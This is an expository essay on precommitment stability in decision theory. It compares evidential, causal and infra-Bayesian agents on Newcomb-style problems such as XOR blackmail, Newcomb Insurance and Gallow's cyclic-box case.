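Take an outcome to be a full record of what the agent observed, what it did and what it received. The post *formalizing newcombian problems with fuzzy infra bayesianism* defines C(π) as the set of outcomes compatible with policy π, meaning those in which the agent never does anything that π forbids. Let P(A | π) be the probability of event A if the agent's policy is π and the predictor responds to it. A problem is "formally causal" if, for any two policies π and π′,

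P(A | π) = P(A | π′) for every event A that lies inside both C(π) and C(π′).

A course of events must be equally likely under any two policies that prescribe the same acts throughout it. This condition rules out predictors that respond to what the agent would have done in a situation that never arises.

Kosoy's proposition is that EDT is stable in formally causal precommitment games. Newcomb's original problem is formally causal because no outcome is compatible with both one-boxing and two-boxing, so the condition holds vacuously. As the proposition implies, one-boxing is worth $990,000 to an evidential agent whether or not the agent has precommitted.

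XOR blackmail isn't formally causal, because the probability of getting no letter depends on the agent's policy, even though an agent who gets no letter never has to decide whether to pay. For this probability, *formalizing newcombian problems with fuzzy infra bayesianism* gives 0.01 for agents who would pay, since they get no letter only if they have termites, and 0.99 for agents who would refuse. Kosoy concludes that EDT is unstable here, since the only policy it recommends is to commit to refusing.

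To see why formal causality helps, take a problem with a single decision, which the agent faces only if it observes h. The value of a policy then has two parts:

V(π) = (contribution of outcomes without h) + P(h | π) × V(act | h).

Outcomes without h are compatible with every policy, so in a formally causal problem they contribute equally to the value of every policy, and P(h | π) is also the same for all policies. Policies then differ only in V(act | h), which is what an evidential agent compares after observing h. It therefore prefers the act that the best policy prescribes and does not need to commit in advance. In XOR blackmail, by contrast, outcomes without the letter cost a payer $10,000 on average and a refuser nothing, but an agent holding the letter no longer counts them.

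If the agent must also decide whether to commit, it has to correctly value what happens if it doesn't. For example, if a fair coin lands heads, the agent gets $300 and then presses one of two buttons that do nothing. If the coin lands tails, the agent gets nothing and has no button to press. The problem is formally causal, since the buttons don't affect the coin. But the policy-based EDT that Everitt and colleagues define conditions on the agent's later acts. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to press either button, heads followed by the left button has a probability of 1/4 and tails has a probability of 1/2. Conditional on a plan to press the left button, the chance of heads is therefore 1/3, and the agent values the plan at $100. It values a commitment to press the left button at $150, because the commitment removes the later choice, so it would pay up to $50 for a useless commitment.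 An act-based agent values both options at $150. Kosoy's evidential agent also conditions on its policy, so her proposition can hold only if her restrictions on the agent's beliefs exclude this case.

Kosoy's framework also assumes that the agent always follows its policy. It therefore doesn't cover the evidential agent that expects occasional lapses and is so sure it is a two-boxer that it needs to commit even when the box is opaque.

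EDT can be stable even in a problem that isn't formally causal. In one example, a predictor fills a transparent box only if it expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing it full. An evidential agent takes both without precommitting and collects $1,001,000. The problem isn't formally causal because the chance that the agent finds the box empty and takes both depends on what it would have done if the box had been full.

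### The condition for CDT

Kosoy's revised treatment of CDT uses a causal diagram. Let K be the agent's commitment, D its later decision and A the act that results:

A = D if K = none

A = the act that K prescribes, otherwise.

The later decision D has effects only through the act A. A game is "trivial" if the commitment K has no direct effect on anything except D and A, so that committing can only replace the later decision and fix the act.

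According to Kosoy, CDT is stable in trivial games. Setting K to "one-box" has the same effects as leaving K at "none" and setting D to "one-box", because A is the same in both cases and nothing else differs. So every commitment has the same causal value as some unbound policy.

Newcomb's problem is trivial in this sense if the agent can bind itself only after the predictor has filled the boxes. A causal agent then has no reason to commit to one-boxing, as with the late contract.

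If the agent can bind itself earlier and the predictor can see the commitment, the diagram gains an arrow from the commitment K to the forecast. Setting K to "one-box" makes the box 99% likely to be full, whereas setting the decision D to "one-box" leaves the forecast unchanged. The game is therefore not trivial. A causal agent would pay for the commitment, so CDT isn't stable in this game.

In some cases, a causal agent has no need to commit even though triviality fails. In XOR blackmail, the predictor may be able to see a commitment to refuse, which adds the same extra arrow to the diagram. The causal agent still gains nothing from committing because it would refuse anyway.

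*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes a related point using diagrams that represent an agent's decision rule separately from its decision. To act as it would have precommitted to act, an agent has to choose the rule instead of the decision and stop conditioning on what it has observed. In Drescher's transparent boxes problem, a causal agent needs both changes. It takes both boxes if it chooses a rule but still conditions on seeing the million. It also takes both boxes if it ignores what it sees but chooses only the decision, because it then treats the forecast as fixed.

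### A weaker condition

Kosoy wants to show that a decision theory based on infra-Bayesianism needs commitments less often than EDT or CDT. An infra-Bayesian agent judges a policy by its worst case. In *formalizing newcombian problems with fuzzy infra bayesianism*, the agent considers every policy that a perfect predictor might have foreseen. If its own act contradicts the forecast, it treats that outcome as impossible and counts no loss from it. In XOR blackmail, the worst case for either policy is therefore one where the forecast is correct, so the agent refuses to pay even though it made no prior commitment.

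Kosoy states that an idealised version of this theory is stable whenever the game is "pseudocausal". The post's version of the condition requires a best policy π* such that any policy whose possible outcomes all lie inside C(π*) is equally good. In other words, an agent can do worse than π* only if it has some chance of acting in a way that π* forbids. XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging meet the condition.

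Drescher's problem with an infallible predictor is not pseudocausal. An agent that always takes both boxes always finds the predictor's box empty, and the best policy would also take the $1,000 in that situation. The agent therefore never visibly departs from the best policy, yet it misses the million. If the predictor sometimes fills the box for such an agent by mistake, the agent will occasionally take both boxes when the million is there, and the problem becomes pseudocausal. If the infra-Bayesian agent plays this version once, it is indifferent between always taking both boxes and taking only the predictor's box when it is full, but it prefers the second policy if it plays enough rounds.

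### Newcomb Insurance

For CDT, Kosoy's definition of stability concerns the ranking of whole policies. A causal agent may rank an unbound policy highest and still abandon it partway through. The philosopher Arif Ahmed gives an example, Newcomb Insurance, in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*.

The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if a highly reliable predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing what is in the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a post by Schwarz, gives the combined payoffs.

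| Choices | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet the forecast was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet the forecast was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet the forecast was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet the forecast was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

A causal agent knows which boxes it took by the time it bets, and it is almost sure that the predictor foresaw this, so it bets that the forecast was right. It can anticipate this bet when choosing between the boxes. If it is confident that the predictor forecast one-boxing, it takes one box, because it expects $125 from one and $25 from both, but it takes both if it is confident of the opposite forecast.

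Whatever the forecast, taking both boxes and betting against the predictor pays $50 more than taking one box and betting on it, and taking one box and betting against the predictor pays $50 more than taking both and betting on it. A causal agent about to take one box would therefore pay up to $50 to commit in advance to taking both boxes and betting that the forecast was wrong.

The forecast is already in place, so the game is trivial, and CDT is stable by Kosoy's definition. A causal agent ranks the same pair of choices just as highly without a commitment, but it wouldn't carry out both. After taking both boxes, it would expect the predictor to have foreseen that and would change its bet. An evidential agent has no use for a commitment, because it takes one box, bets that the forecast was right and expects almost $125.

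Ahmed challenges a principle behind two-boxing, that an agent shouldn't choose an option if it knows that some identifiable alternative would leave it better off. He argues that anyone who accepts this for single choices should accept it for sequences, but CDT violates the sequential version. Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, adds that CDT can lead to a guaranteed loss. When choosing an act, a causal agent ignores what the act indicates about the forecast, but it uses that evidence in later decisions.

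Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer devised a case of such a loss, and Schwarz also discusses it. An agent may buy one of two boxes for $1, and a reliable predictor has put $3 in each box it predicted the agent would not buy. Beforehand, the agent can pay 20 cents to avoid the offer. On their account, a causal agent foresees that it will buy a box and probably lose money, so it pays the 20 cents. An evidential agent neither pays the fee nor buys a box.

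### Schwarz's reply

Schwarz rejects the sequential principle because an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later acts like those of another person. Two people who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would have done better had both cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone. Likewise, an agent in front of the boxes can't also place the later bet.

He denies that the agent should regret taking one box. If it had taken both, it would have bet on the predictor and received only $25. The agent may think that with both boxes it could now bet against the predictor and make $175, but that result requires a different choice at each stage.

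This is a reasonable defence of an agent that can't bind itself. It is weaker for one that can, since a binding commitment gives the agent control over both choices. Schwarz addresses this in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* with a version in which the agent may toss a fair coin to choose between the boxes. The predictor foresees the decision to toss but not how the coin lands. An agent that controls both choices can't settle on one-boxing and betting on the predictor, because taking both boxes and betting against the predictor would always pay $50 more. The only plan it wouldn't want to change is to toss the coin and bet against the predictor, which pays $75 on average. An agent that makes the choices separately can settle on one box and collect $125.

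Schwarz concludes that an agent with the power to bind its later choices shouldn't use it. This is hard to justify under CDT once the predictor has acted. An agent confident that the opaque box is full would gain $50 by binding itself to take both boxes and bet against the predictor. Binding is unattractive because it is evidence that the box contains less, and under CDT the agent should disregard such evidence. Before the prediction, a causal agent has a reason to give up the power to bind itself. If the predictor would notice, and the agent would then settle on one-boxing, giving it up is worth $50.

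Schwarz also proves, more generally, that in a short sequence of choices where no new information arrives, each act in a ratifiable plan is ratifiable when the agent comes to choose it. The proof assumes a more technical condition and that the agent always knows what it would do later if it acted differently now. Under these assumptions, CDT lets an agent carry out any ratifiable plan without a commitment, provided CDT permits every ratifiable act. Schwarz prefers a stricter version of CDT that permits only the best ratifiable acts, and the coin case shows that the result fails for that version.

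Dmitri Gallow describes a more troublesome case in a comment on the post. An agent picks box A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next box in the cycle A, B, C, A. A reliable predictor has forecast which box the agent will end up with. It left that box empty, put $100 in the next one and put a bill for $100 in the one before. If the agent assigns probability x to keeping its box, then under CDT keeping it is worth 100x − 100 dollars and exchanging it is worth 100x − 60, so the agent always pays to exchange. It then almost certainly holds an empty box and has lost $60. Choosing B and keeping it would have been $60 better than choosing A and exchanging it for B, so the agent should be willing to pay up to $60 beforehand to rule out the exchange.

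Schwarz replies that no box is a ratifiable choice at the start, so the agent has to remain undecided or pick at random. If it picks at random and then sees which box it has, it has learned something new, so his result doesn't apply. He admits the case is still worrying, because it suggests CDT may run into further trouble when agents receive information between choices.
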